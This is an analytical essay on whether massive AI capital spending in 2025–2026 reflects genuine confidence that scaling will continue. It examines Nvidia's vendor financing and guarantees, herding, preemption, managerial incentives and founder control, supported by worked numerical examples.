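3. Nvidia books $30 billion of revenue. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost it $7.5 billion.

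Nvidia now has its cash back and has in effect swapped chips that cost it $7.5 billion for shares priced at $30 billion. If it had chips to spare, it would have risked only $7.5 billion. In a shortage, another customer would have paid $30 billion for the same chips, so Nvidia gave up that $30 billion. An investment like this is therefore much better evidence of a vendor's belief when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, than when they are plentiful.

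It also makes demand look more independent than it is. Suppose a vendor's sales develop like this:

| Source of the buyer's money | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' own revenue and outside investors | 80 | 80 |
| The vendor | 20 | 50 |
| Reported revenue | 100 | 130 |

Revenue grew by 30%, although customers spent no more of their own money or outside investors' money. If the lab rents its compute, the vendor's accounts may show only a sale to a cloud company, and not that the vendor's own money paid for it.

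The same deal can also look like three separate signs of confidence, because it appears as the vendor's investment, the lab's order and the cloud company's capital spending. If all three rest on a single judgment about AI, an outsider should count them as one sign.

### Guarantees, and $500 billion not yet raised

Nvidia has since relied more on guarantees, which require no cash upfront. Its shares fell 5% when reports in July 2026 said it might guarantee up to $250 billion for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. The deal it signed in August was for up to $105 billion. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives investors' reaction as the likely reason for the change.

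The terms resemble Meta's guarantee for Hyperion, except that the guarantor is a supplier rather than the tenant. OpenAI leases the campus from SB Energy for 20 years. *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) explains that if OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia covers the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers by reletting or selling the site. OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt. The guarantee takes effect in phases as buildings become ready, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

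In return, the campus will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. Peddie quotes Kress's estimate that each generation of chips there could bring in $150–200 billion in revenue, or $109–145 billion in gross profit at a 72.5% margin. If OpenAI bought one full generation of chips and then defaulted, Nvidia could pay the whole $105 billion out of that profit and still have money left. It would lose heavily only if OpenAI failed after the buildings were ready but before it had bought most of the chips.

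Nvidia also has a competitive reason to offer the guarantee. OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, and Anthropic is working on one too. A 20-year site reserved for Nvidia's systems helps keep OpenAI as a customer, which would be valuable even if total demand for AI stopped growing.

A financing plan that Nvidia announced a week earlier is much weaker evidence. Nvidia said it had partnered with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure, but that figure is a target, much like Stargate's. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion* (2026) reports that the six firms signed memorandums of understanding, and that Nvidia did not disclose financial terms, a timetable or any commitments by individual firms.

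Nvidia has the option to back up to $125 billion of these deals, or 25%. The terms of that backing would determine how much the investors' own judgment matters. If the projects lost $100 billion, Nvidia would bear the whole loss if it had agreed to absorb the first losses, but only $25 billion if it had agreed to share losses in proportion, which would leave investors with the other $75 billion. Only the second arrangement would give investors a strong reason to study the demand for AI.

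### Nvidia's reply

Kress raised the criticism herself in August: "we know some will call this circular financing. We see it differently." She said that labs have more customers than they can serve but are too young to have the credit ratings that landlords and lenders want, so Nvidia's support lets them meet existing demand. She added that the investments in labs were a small fraction of expected free cash flow. That seems fair, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter alone. Danni Hewson of the investment firm AJ Bell says in Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) that some circularity was inevitable with so few companies in the field.

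The evidence for existing demand is good. Chip rents rose in 2026, and Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute. A start-up that borrows from its supplier to fill real orders is serving customers who already exist. But this shows only that demand is strong now, not that it will last for the 20 years of the Ohio leases.

Kress also said that Nvidia's risk is limited because other customers could use the equipment. That protects Nvidia if one lab fails while the others grow, but much less if demand falls everywhere, since Nvidia would then face defaults, falling orders and unsold parts at the same time.

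Her claim that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits" is weaker still. She was describing deals in which Nvidia promises to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity and takes a share of rental revenue above that minimum. She said the promise "gives lenders the confidence" to finance the project. Lenders who rely on it are partly judging Nvidia, much as other neocloud lenders judge the tenant.

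Nvidia expects labs that need its financial support to account for roughly a quarter of its sales next year, or about $185 billion if it meets its latest forecast. It won't pay for all of those chips itself, because some of its support consists of guarantees, which cost it nothing unless the customer defaults. Customers with strong credit, or with the backing of a company that has it, will account for the rest of its sales, but some of them are hyperscalers that buy chips to rent to the same labs.

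### Cloud companies that own part of their tenants

Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in the labs and also rent them computing capacity. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google has also invested billions. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab's restructuring in October 2025, and it agreed to invest in Anthropic the following month. All three also compete with the labs, Google most directly with Gemini.

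A cloud company's investment in an AI lab can also come back to it as revenue. If it invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it all on renting the company's servers, the company reports $10 billion of revenue and a larger order book, which helps it justify more construction. But it usually has to build the data center first and recover the expense over years, whereas Nvidia is paid for chips when it sells them. Investing in a customer is therefore riskier for a cloud company than for a chip vendor.

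Ownership also gives a cloud company better information. A large shareholder may see a lab's accounts and plans long before the public does, so its decision to keep investing is more revealing than its original investment. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets, which suggests a favorable but cautious judgment. But a stake also makes the cloud company's public praise less credible, because the company's profit increases when the lab's valuation rises. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from its investments in Anthropic. The cloud division's operating income excludes such gains, so it is a better measure of whether data centers earn money.

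Gains in one of the three roles partly offset losses in another. If Claude takes customers from Gemini, Google loses sales of its own model but earns more from Anthropic's cloud payments and from its stake in Anthropic. If Anthropic fails, Google loses a cloud customer and an investment, but Gemini may gain customers. So an investment in a lab may show only that the cloud company wants a share of AI revenue whichever lab wins. But a fall in demand for all models would hurt all three roles, so together they are a bet on AI, though not specifically on larger training runs.

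### The companies that build the factories

Nvidia designs its chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. These manufacturers pay for factories that take years to build and need to run for many more, so their expansion plans are better evidence of lasting demand than Nvidia's chip sales are.

TSMC announced in January 2026 that it would spend $52–56 billion on capex that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. When asked whether AI demand was real, chief executive C. C. Wei said he was nervous too, because careless investment on that scale would be a disaster for TSMC. In December 2025, Micron had raised its capex plan for fiscal 2026 to about $20 billion. Both increases were large, but much smaller in percentage terms than the hyperscalers'. Memory was still so scarce in August that Kress expected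 prices to rise further in 2027. The shortage could mean that memory makers doubted the boom would last, or that they couldn't build fast enough.

Nvidia has taken on part of its suppliers' risk by making long-term commitments to them. PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results* quotes Huang as saying that suppliers can "take it to the bank" when Nvidia makes such a commitment. These commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mostly because of memory contracts.

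Suppose a memory factory costs 20 and would earn 28 over its life if demand lasted, but nothing otherwise. Its owner stands to gain 8 or lose 20, so the owner's belief threshold is 71%. If Nvidia guarantees the first 12 of those earnings, the owner can lose only 8, and the threshold drops to 50%.

However, about 70% of Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments falls due by January 2028, and only $26 billion after January 2029. A factory started in late 2026 might not open until 2028 or 2029, when the existing commitments will have largely run out. Unless Nvidia extends them, the factory's owner is risking its own money on demand lasting into the 2030s.

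A supplier can still base its investment on other companies' opinions. Wei said he had spent months talking to TSMC's customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them. He was reassured that AI was helping their businesses, and he also checked that they could pay.

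## Fear of falling behind, preemption and herding

Executives have said that building too little could hurt them more than building too much, which is a reason to spend that doesn't require much confidence in AI. In July 2024, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the industry would soon have too many data centers and whether models were close to "some kind of wall". Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) records his answer that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us". He said spare infrastructure would last a long time and be useful across the company. As for the wall, he expected other improvements to keep models progressing "regardless of how that plays out". His case for spending therefore didn't depend on scaling, and he made it four months before the plateau reports.

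Mark Zuckerberg went further on the Access podcast in September 2025, saying that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that he thought the risk of building too slowly was higher (Fortune, 2025). He argued that if superintelligence is possible in three years and Meta has built as if it would take five, the company will be out of position for what he expects to be the most important technology in history (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). Meta had just promised at least $600 billion for US infrastructure and operations through 2028, so he was accepting that about a third of that sum might be wasted. In the same interview, he called an AI bubble "quite possible" (Sources, *I saw Meta's new AI lab*).

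Both men admit that a company can spend heavily while doubting that it will need everything it builds. The argument is also convenient for them because it gives them an excuse if they overspend.

### How fear lowers the threshold

In the base example, with its gain of 100 or loss of 60, a company that doesn't build loses nothing. Now suppose that failing to build costs the company 80 if scaling continues, because rivals take its customers. Building then leaves it 180 better off than not building if scaling continues, and 60 worse off if it stops. It should build if

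180p − 60(1 − p) ≥ 0

which is true when p is at least 25%. Pichai's point about finding other uses for spare capacity lowers the threshold again. The last row of the table assumes that these uses reduce the loss from 60 to 20.

| Loss from building if scaling stops | Loss from not building if scaling continues | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 20 | 80 | 10% |

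With the numbers in the middle row, a company that puts the chance at 30% expects to lose 12 if it builds and 24 if it doesn't, so it builds even though it expects the project to lose money. An outsider who assumes that companies build only when they expect a profit would overestimate its confidence.

The same reasoning affects how much a company builds. Suppose it sees a 25% chance of needing five gigawatts and a 75% chance of needing only two. If being a gigawatt short costs four times as much as having a gigawatt idle, each extra gigawatt is worth building when the chance of needing it is above 20%. The company therefore builds all five, although it thinks it will probably need only two.

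In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more, and that Meta should build early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases". If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra compute for its existing apps and advertising, or perhaps sell it to outside companies, which were asking for it almost every week. In the "very worst case", Meta would have built a couple of years too early and would take some loss and depreciation while it grew into the capacity. Meta's capacity is therefore a poor guide to when Zuckerberg thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive.

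### Building before rivals do

Fear of rivals can lead a company to preempt them, which means investing early to gain a position before they do or to discourage them from investing. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit showed how an established company can use capacity to keep a competitor out. Suppose a unit of computing capacity costs 50 to build and 10 to run. Before it builds, a company needs a price of at least 60. Afterward, it will serve customers at any price above 10, because the 50 is already spent. A rival that knows this may expect the price to fall to 40 if it enters, and stay out because it would need 60 to cover its own costs.

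Preemption works only if the first company can't recover its money and its equipment stays useful long enough to deter a rival. Chips that lose most of their value within a few years are a weak deterrent. The largest companies also don't seem to have deterred one another, since Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all kept raising their spending, though they may have discouraged smaller companies from competing.

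Preemption is more plausible for land, electricity and chips, which are scarce enough that one company's order can leave less for others. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors on the October 2025 call that Meta was preparing sites so it could add capacity quickly in later years. A company might secure a site with a grid connection mainly because another would be hard to find in 2028.

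Preemption can also explain why companies build so early. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied two companies that can each adopt a technology now or wait for it to get cheaper. As an illustration, suppose the equipment costs 100 today and its price falls by 10 a year for six years. The first company to build earns 100 before paying for the equipment, and the second ends up with a profit of 20. A company without a rival would wait until year six, pay 40 and keep 60. But if each company expects the other to build in year six, it will prefer to build in year five and keep 50. The other will then try to build in year four, and so on back to year two, when the equipment costs 80 and the first company keeps 20, the same as the second.

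The first data center opens four years earlier than it would have without a rival, although neither company has become more optimistic about the technology. The early date is therefore not a sign of unusual confidence.

### A race for one prize

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) that when companies race for a prize that mostly goes to the winner, they can spend more on research in total than would be best for society.

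A simple contest shows why total spending is hard to interpret. Suppose the prize is worth 250 if scaling continues and nothing if it stops, and everyone puts the chance that it continues at 40%, so the prize is worth 100 on average. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With n equally capable companies, each spends:

spending per company = 100 × (n − 1) / n²

Two companies would spend 25 each, or 50 in total, while five would spend 16 each, or 80 in total. Total spending is 60% higher with five companies, although everyone still puts the chance at 40%. If one company owned all five, it would have no reason to make them outspend one another.

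Total spending can exceed the value of the prize if the companies overrate their chances. If each of the five thinks it has a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 100, each might be willing to spend up to 30, for a total of 150. Their chances add up to 150%, so they can't all be right. Wachter and Wachter's test addresses this possibility by treating each hyperscaler as if it expected to be the only survivor.

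Zuckerberg seems to believe in something like this contest. He told investors that whichever company is best at a particular AI capability will get a large part of the value of that capability, though he doubted that one company would be best at everything. The blog post *AI Capex Arms Race* argues that in such a market, a company that slows down is betting that AI will bring less change than its competitors believe, and few boards will make that bet.

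### Copying, and how many opinions five budgets contain

Herding means copying others' decisions instead of acting on one's own information. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) describes people who choose one after another and can see what earlier people chose but not what they knew. Later people may reasonably ignore their own information because the earlier choices seem to convey more.

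Suppose five companies start with even odds that scaling will continue. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They then decide in turn whether to build, and each can see the earlier decisions. A company builds if it thinks scaling is more likely than not to continue, and follows its own test if the evidence is evenly balanced. The first two decisions therefore reveal those companies' test results. If both build, a third company with a bad result still puts the chance at 70%, because two good results outweigh one bad one. It builds, and so do the fourth and fifth, whatever their tests show.

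An outsider who sees five companies building has therefore learned the results of only two tests, which put the chance that scaling continues at about 84%. If the companies had ignored one another and all built based on their own tests, that chance would have been about 99%. If scaling is going to stop, there is a 9% chance that the first two companies both get misleading results and all five build as a result.

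Fear of falling behind makes this problem worse by lowering the threshold for building. At a threshold of 37.5%, the second company will build even if its own test is bad, because the first company's good result brings the odds back to 50%. At 25%, the first company will also build after a bad test, because the odds are still 30%.

| Belief threshold | Companies whose decision depends on their own test | Chance that scaling continues, after all five build |
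|---|---|---|
| 50% | The first two | 84% |
| 37.5% | The first | 70% |
| 25% | None | 50% |

In the bottom row, an outsider learns nothing from five enormous budgets. Real budgets are more informative because companies choose how much to spend as well as whether to spend, and their private information is more detailed than a single test. But even in a milder version of the example, an outsider who counts Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle as five independent opinions will be overconfident.

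The companies in Banerjee's kind of herd are sincere. The third company thinks scaling will probably continue, but it bases that belief on what the first two did. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, describes a less sincere kind of copying. The managers in their model care about their reputations, and investors know that good managers tend to receive similar information while bad ones receive noise. Managers therefore look incompetent if they fail alone, but only unlucky if everyone else fails too.

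Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 30% chance that scaling continues. In the base example, without any cost of falling behind, building would lose the company 12 on average. But suppose he personally loses 10 if he is wrong alone and 2 if his competitors made the same mistake, and being right earns him nothing extra. If he builds along with the others, his expected loss is 70% of 2, or 1.4. If he refuses, it is 30% of 10, or 3. He builds, even though he thinks scaling will probably stop and expects his shareholders to lose money. This explanation fits a hired chief executive better than Zuckerberg, whose voting control makes him hard to remove.

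### What a new factory does to rivals' shares

Share prices offer some evidence on whether one company's investment is good or bad news for its competitors. If the budget mainly shows that the whole industry has better prospects, rivals' shares should rise too, which finance researchers call a contagion effect. If it mainly shows that the company will take business from its rivals, their shares should fall.

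In *Intra-Industry Effects of Corporate Capital Investment Announcements*, Chen, Ho and Shih (2007) studied 250 announcements by 153 American companies in 66 industries between 1989 and 1998. About half concerned new capacity, and most of the others were increases in capital budgets. The researchers left out any company that had made another announcement within three days. They compared two-day share returns with those expected from the movement of the whole market.

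| Group | Average two-day return, relative to prediction |
|---|---|
| Companies announcing investment | +0.46% |
| Their rivals, all announcements | −0.28% |
| Rivals, when the announcer was first in its industry | −0.48% |
| Rivals, when the announcer was a follower | −0.08%, not statistically significant |

Rivals also lost more when the announcing company's shares did well and when the rivals had a lot of debt. Investors seem to have treated a typical investment more as a competitive threat than as good news for everyone. This is unusual, because earlier studies of earnings, dividends and bankruptcies mostly found that rivals' shares moved in the same direction as the announcer's. The difference between first movers and followers also fits preemption, since a follower mostly takes back some of the leader's advantage.

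In 1989 prices, the average announcing firm gained $49 million in value and the average rival lost $16 million. Chen and colleagues conclude that about a third of the gain came from rivals. But $16 million is the loss for a single rival, and many of the industries had dozens of rivals, so their combined losses may have been larger than the announcing firm's gain.

The evidence is weaker for any particular industry. Rivals' losses were statistically significant in only eight of the 66 industries, including car makers and aluminum producers but not software or semiconductors. A small average loss could also hide some contagion, because good news for the industry would offset part of the competitive threat. The test is hard to repeat on hyperscalers because they usually announce their budgets along with their earnings. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that Meta's spending reflects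 good news about AI that applies equally to Google.

### Telling fear from knowledge

The companies might all be spending because they have seen the same encouraging results. To an outsider, the rise in capex would look much the same as if they were racing or copying one another. A better test would be to watch what the others do when one company stops building for a reason unrelated to AI, such as running out of cash.

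| Why the others were building | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Each has good private information | Carry on as before |
| Preemption | Build with less urgency |
| A race | Spend more each, but less in total |
| Copying those who seem informed | Carry on, if they know why the company stopped |
| Safety in numbers | Become more cautious, with fewer companies to share the blame |

In the contest above, for instance, if one of the five companies left, each of the other four would raise its spending from 16 to 18.75, while the total would fall from 80 to 75. The test can't separate private information from Banerjee's kind of copying, and a company as large as Amazon rarely stops building for a reason unrelated to AI.

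Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that Meta had repeatedly built what it thought was an aggressive amount of capacity and then found profitable uses for more, especially in its existing business. A company that raises its budget after running short is acting on its own information. The glut that Sandler asked about in 2024 had also not appeared two years later, when Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year. Some of the spending that seemed driven by fear may therefore have been good forecasting. But both examples concern demand for compute, which can be strong whether or not larger training runs are still worthwhile.

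### Apple, which did not follow

Apple had the money to join the AI spending boom but didn't. Its capex has stayed roughly flat since early 2023 and is less than 5% of its sales, according to 智通财经's *AI资本开支狂潮下的“异类”* (2026). finanzen.at's *22%* (2026) puts Apple's capex at $6.8 billion for the nine months to June 2026, about 4% of what Amazon spent in the nine months to September.

Apple's managers may doubt that AI will be as valuable as their competitors think. Or they may have similar beliefs but less to gain, since Apple has no cloud business. Suppose that if scaling continued, Apple would gain only 40 by building and lose only 10 by not building. If scaling stopped, it would still lose 60 by building. Its threshold would then be 60/110, or about 55%. If Apple and Google both put the chance that scaling would continue at 50%, only Google would build.

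Apple may also be waiting. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the second company to adopt a technology can do as well as the first, because it pays less for the equipment. In October 2026, finanzen.at listed a news story that Apple was looking into AI servers with its own chips, which would fit this explanation. Or Apple may be behind. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* used a language model to score companies' annual reports for AI adoption. Of the seven largest American technology companies, only Apple has not had the top score since 2023. The researchers add that many people see Apple as lagging its peers.

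Apple's restraint shows that a giant technology company can resist the pressure to copy its rivals, but it is weaker evidence of what Apple believes about scaling. If Apple would stay out 95% of the time as a pessimist and 80% of the time as an optimist, then an outsider who sees it stay out should lower their estimate that it is optimistic only from 50% to 46%.

### Fear still needs a prize

The best reply to these arguments is that a company fears falling behind only if it thinks scaling might pay off. In the reworked example, a company that is sure scaling will stop loses 60 by building and nothing by staying out, so it stays out. Fear of missing out lowers the threshold for building from 37.5% to 25%, but not to zero. If missing out would cost 440 instead of 80, the threshold would be 10%, and at 1,040 it would be 5%.

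A company that acts on such a small chance must also think the stakes are huge. If it risks losing $200 billion for a 10% chance of success, it must think success is worth at least $1.8 trillion more than missing out. Even if later companies copy earlier budgets, the first company to build in Banerjee's model has only its own information to go on. The earliest large budgets should therefore count for more as evidence of what insiders believe than the ones that followed.

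The reply is weaker if companies are competing for something other than better AI. A cloud company that runs short of capacity may lose its customers' other business too, whether or not models improve. If that would cost it 60, the threshold falls to zero, as it did when ordinary customers brought in 60.

The fears executives describe therefore matter. Zuckerberg compared superintelligence arriving in three years with it arriving in five, so in that interview he took its arrival for granted and doubted only the timing. In 2024, Pichai left open whether larger training runs would keep producing better models and pointed to Search, YouTube and cloud customers as reasons to build anyway.

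## Managers' incentives, founder control and sunk costs

Executives can gain from projects that lose money for their shareholders. Economists call this an agency problem. Where it is serious, a large budget reflects executives' own interests as well as how much they expect AI to earn.

### Spare cash and empire building

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) explains why rich companies might invest too much. It defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that should earn more than its cost of capital. The usual accounting measure instead subtracts whatever the company actually invested. Shareholders would like to receive the leftover cash, but managers would often rather keep it, because a bigger company gives them more power, executive pay tends to rise with sales, and growth creates senior jobs for middle managers.

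Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the ten largest oil companies had combined cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. By then the industry had too much capacity, but it kept exploring, even though what it found was worth an estimated 60 to 90 cents per dollar spent. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about, as when Exxon bought an office-equipment maker and Mobil bought a retailer. An outsider who inferred from their exploration budgets that oil executives expected high returns would have been wrong.

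Hyperscalers have had plenty of cash, but Jensen's theory applies only if they have run out of good projects, and people disagree about whether they have. He also expected companies that need outside money to face more scrutiny, and by late 2026 three of the four largest hyperscalers were spending more than they took in. However, he recommended borrowing to pay shareholders, which leaves managers with less to spend, while borrowing to build data centers leaves them with more.

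### A private benefit of 15

Suppose the decider in the base example, with its gain of 100 or loss of 60, also receives a private benefit worth 15, such as prestige, whether or not scaling continues. He otherwise cares about shareholders' money as if it were his own. He builds if

115p − 45(1 − p) ≥ 0

which is true when p is at least 45/160, or about 28%, down from 37.5%. If he puts the chance at 30%, he expects to come out 3 ahead while his shareholders expect to lose 12.

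Most hired executives own a tiny part of their company, so a much smaller private benefit can sway them. Someone with 1% of the shares would gain 1 or lose 0.6 from the same project, so a private benefit of 0.6 would bring the threshold down to zero. An owner of 13% would need a benefit of 7.8.

### Which companies investors trust with a new project

If investors worry about empire building, they should dislike new projects at companies with spare cash and few opportunities. *Agency Problems and Capital Expenditure Announcements* (Brailsford and Yeoh, 2004) tested this with 170 announcements by Australian companies between July 1995 and December 1997. Australian companies rarely published regular spending plans, so most of these announcements were probably news to investors. The paper measured opportunities by the ratio of a company's market value to its book value. The table shows share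 returns over the 11 trading days around the announcement, adjusted for the market and for the company's own returns in a quiet period about a year earlier.

| | Few growth opportunities | Good growth opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| High cash flow | −2.0% | +3.9% |
| Low cash flow | −1.8% | +1.7% |

The average over all 170 announcements was close to zero, but the two columns differ greatly, so opportunities clearly mattered. The evidence for Jensen's theory is weaker. Among companies with few opportunities, those with more cash did only 0.2 points worse, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. A finer analysis supports the theory better. In the two hours around the news, companies in the bottom quarter for opportunities and the top quarter for cash did about four points worse than the separate effects of those two traits would predict.

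The share of the company that managers owned made no significant difference, and Benefield's American study found no clear link either. The earlier studies that Brailsford and Yeoh review consistently found that investors welcome spending by companies with good opportunities, but their findings on spending by other companies conflict.

Investors value the largest hyperscalers at far more than their book value, which puts these companies in the right-hand column. But the ratio of market value to book value reflects investors' hopes. If investors are too optimistic about AI, they will see good opportunities where there are few and approve of managers who expand their companies for their own benefit.

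### Sincere but overconfident

A manager who wants only what is best for shareholders can still overinvest. Richard Roll argued in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (1986) that executives overpay for other companies because they trust their own valuations too much. He thought managers with a good record were especially prone to this.

Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, extended the idea to ordinary investment. Their model assumes an interest rate of zero, so a rational chief executive invests until the last dollar returns exactly one dollar. One who overestimates returns by 20% and has enough cash keeps investing until the last dollar actually returns 1/1.2, or about 83 cents. If he has to issue shares to fund the investment, he invests less, because he thinks the market undervalues them.

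Malmendier and Tate identified overconfident chief executives from their personal holdings, using data on 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. Chief executives' wealth and careers already depend on one company, so they should normally cash in valuable stock options early. The researchers classed executives as overconfident if they repeatedly held such options too long, kept one until the option's final year, or regularly bought more of the company's stock.

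When cash flow rose by a dollar, executives who repeatedly held their options too long raised investment by about 23 cents more than their peers. The effect was strongest at companies that depended on selling shares to raise extra money. Inside information is an unlikely explanation, because the average executive who held on too long beat the S&P 500 only 46% of the time.

Better incentives would not solve this problem, since an overconfident executive already believes he is serving his shareholders. An outsider can still infer his belief from his spending, but that belief is poor evidence of whether scaling will continue. If a chief executive puts the chance that scaling continues at 50% when his evidence supports only 30%, he builds, and an outsider correctly concludes that he puts the chance above 37.5%.

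Alphabet's and Meta's plans to sell shares fit this model badly, since an overconfident executive would avoid selling shares he thought were too cheap. Amazon's heavy borrowing fits it better, although a well-calibrated company might also choose debt.

### Who can overrule whom

When a hired chief executive makes a mistake, a board that shareholders can replace may block it. Some of the largest spenders lack that check because their founders hold special shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13% of Meta's shares and 60% of its votes, according to Westfield's *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). At SpaceX, which now includes xAI, Elon Musk kept more than 82% of the votes after the company went public in June 2026, according to JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026). The last four rows of the table use rounded figures from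 the companies' 2025 proxy statements.

| Company | Largest insiders | Share of votes | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | More than 82% | Musk |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half together | Hired chief executive |
| Oracle | Larry Ellison | About 40% | Hired chief executives |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | Under 10% | Hired chief executive |
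| Microsoft | All directors and executives | Under 1% | Hired chief executive |

Page and Brin together could replace Alphabet's board, which employs Sundar Pichai, even if every other shareholder objected. Ellison does not hold a majority of Oracle's votes, but his opponents would need about 83% of all the other votes to reach one. Shareholders at Amazon and Microsoft could in principle replace the whole board. But they rarely vote on budgets, and thousands of scattered owners seldom organize to replace a board, so the practical difference between these companies is smaller than the difference in voting power.

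Musk's position is the most secure. His special shares carry ten votes each. The Council of Institutional Investors objects in a letter that the holders of these shares elect 51% of the directors as long as even one such share exists (CII, 2026). Only those holders can remove him as chief executive, so he would have to vote against himself (Fortune, 2026). In early 2024, he wanted only about 25% of the votes at Tesla, "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned."

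### SpaceX's spending plans

SpaceX's capex rose from $6.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $19.6 billion a year later, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. AI accounted for $16.4 billion of the $19.6 billion, Sriram (2026) reports in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) gives a fourth-quarter forecast of $35–40 billion, but Sriram reports that the company expects spending to stay near its third-quarter level.

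Estimates for 2027 are further apart. Kiplinger's *SpaceX’s Vision of the Future Requires Sky-High Spending* cites an S&P Global estimate of nearly $200 billion, and Finance.ua gives $278 billion. SpaceX hopes to add 10 gigawatts of data centers that year. At Hargreaves Lansdown's figure of $30–50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $300–500 billion, so both estimates seem to be based on SpaceX missing its target or building more cheaply.

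Some of the money will go to rockets and a chip factory. Most of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from renting computing capacity to companies such as Anthropic and Google, so the data centers are mainly a bet on demand for compute and weaker evidence of Musk's faith in his own models. The bet is risky because SpaceX rents out the capacity on short contracts and would bear much of the loss if demand fell.

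Investors can't remove Musk, and their one remaining check on him is to refuse to lend SpaceX money or buy its new shares. The company had $51 billion in net cash at the end of September, and Hargreaves Lansdown expects it to need more within six months.

### What a controlling founder's money reveals

A founder's spending is probably better evidence of sincerity than a hired executive's. If Meta wasted the "couple of hundred billion dollars" that Zuckerberg has said he is willing to risk, his 13% stake would bear about $26 billion of the loss. He also has less reason to spend for appearances. In Bebchuk and Stole's model, managers overinvest because they care about today's share price, which matters less to Zuckerberg because shareholders can't dismiss him.

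A founder such as Mark Zuckerberg may want to build superintelligence for its own sake, and that private benefit could be worth billions to him. He bears only part of the cost of pursuing it, since other shareholders own 87% of Meta. If he is wrong about the spending, nobody inside the company can make him stop.

Reality Labs, Meta's division for virtual reality and smart glasses, shows how long that can last. Its operating loss grew from $6.6 billion in 2020 to about $19 billion in 2025 and totaled roughly $84 billion over the six years, according to Meta's financial reports. Zuckerberg renamed the company after the metaverse, the virtual world he hoped to create. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, and his fortune shrank too. That October, the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged him to limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Meta cut thousands of jobs,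 but the division's losses grew in each of the next three years.

Zuckerberg almost certainly meant it, but the investment in Reality Labs has not yet paid off. It still could, since smart glasses may become a large business, and failure would not prove that the bet was unreasonable. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because cloud companies have customers waiting for their products, which Reality Labs never had, and Meta can use spare AI chips to improve its advertising. But the AI bet is much larger. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Meta's capex would exceed six years of Reality Labs losses in under eight months.

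### Do founder-controlled companies spend faster?

If founders were more confident or less restrained than other executives, their companies' spending might grow faster. The table shows capex in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from the companies' own results.

| Company | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 6.9 | 19.6 | 184% |
| Amazon | 35.1 | 75.8 | 116% |
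| Alphabet | 24.0 | 51.4 | 114% |
| Meta | 19.4 | 35 | 80% |
| Microsoft | 34.9 | 45.2 | 30% |

Combined spending rose by 111% at SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, where founders hold most of the votes, and by 73% at Amazon and Microsoft. This is weak evidence that founder control affects spending growth, because even if it had no effect, three companies picked at random from these five would rank this high or higher 40% of the time. Amazon, which has no controlling founder, increased its spending faster than Meta, and late deliveries of data center capacity held Microsoft's spending down.

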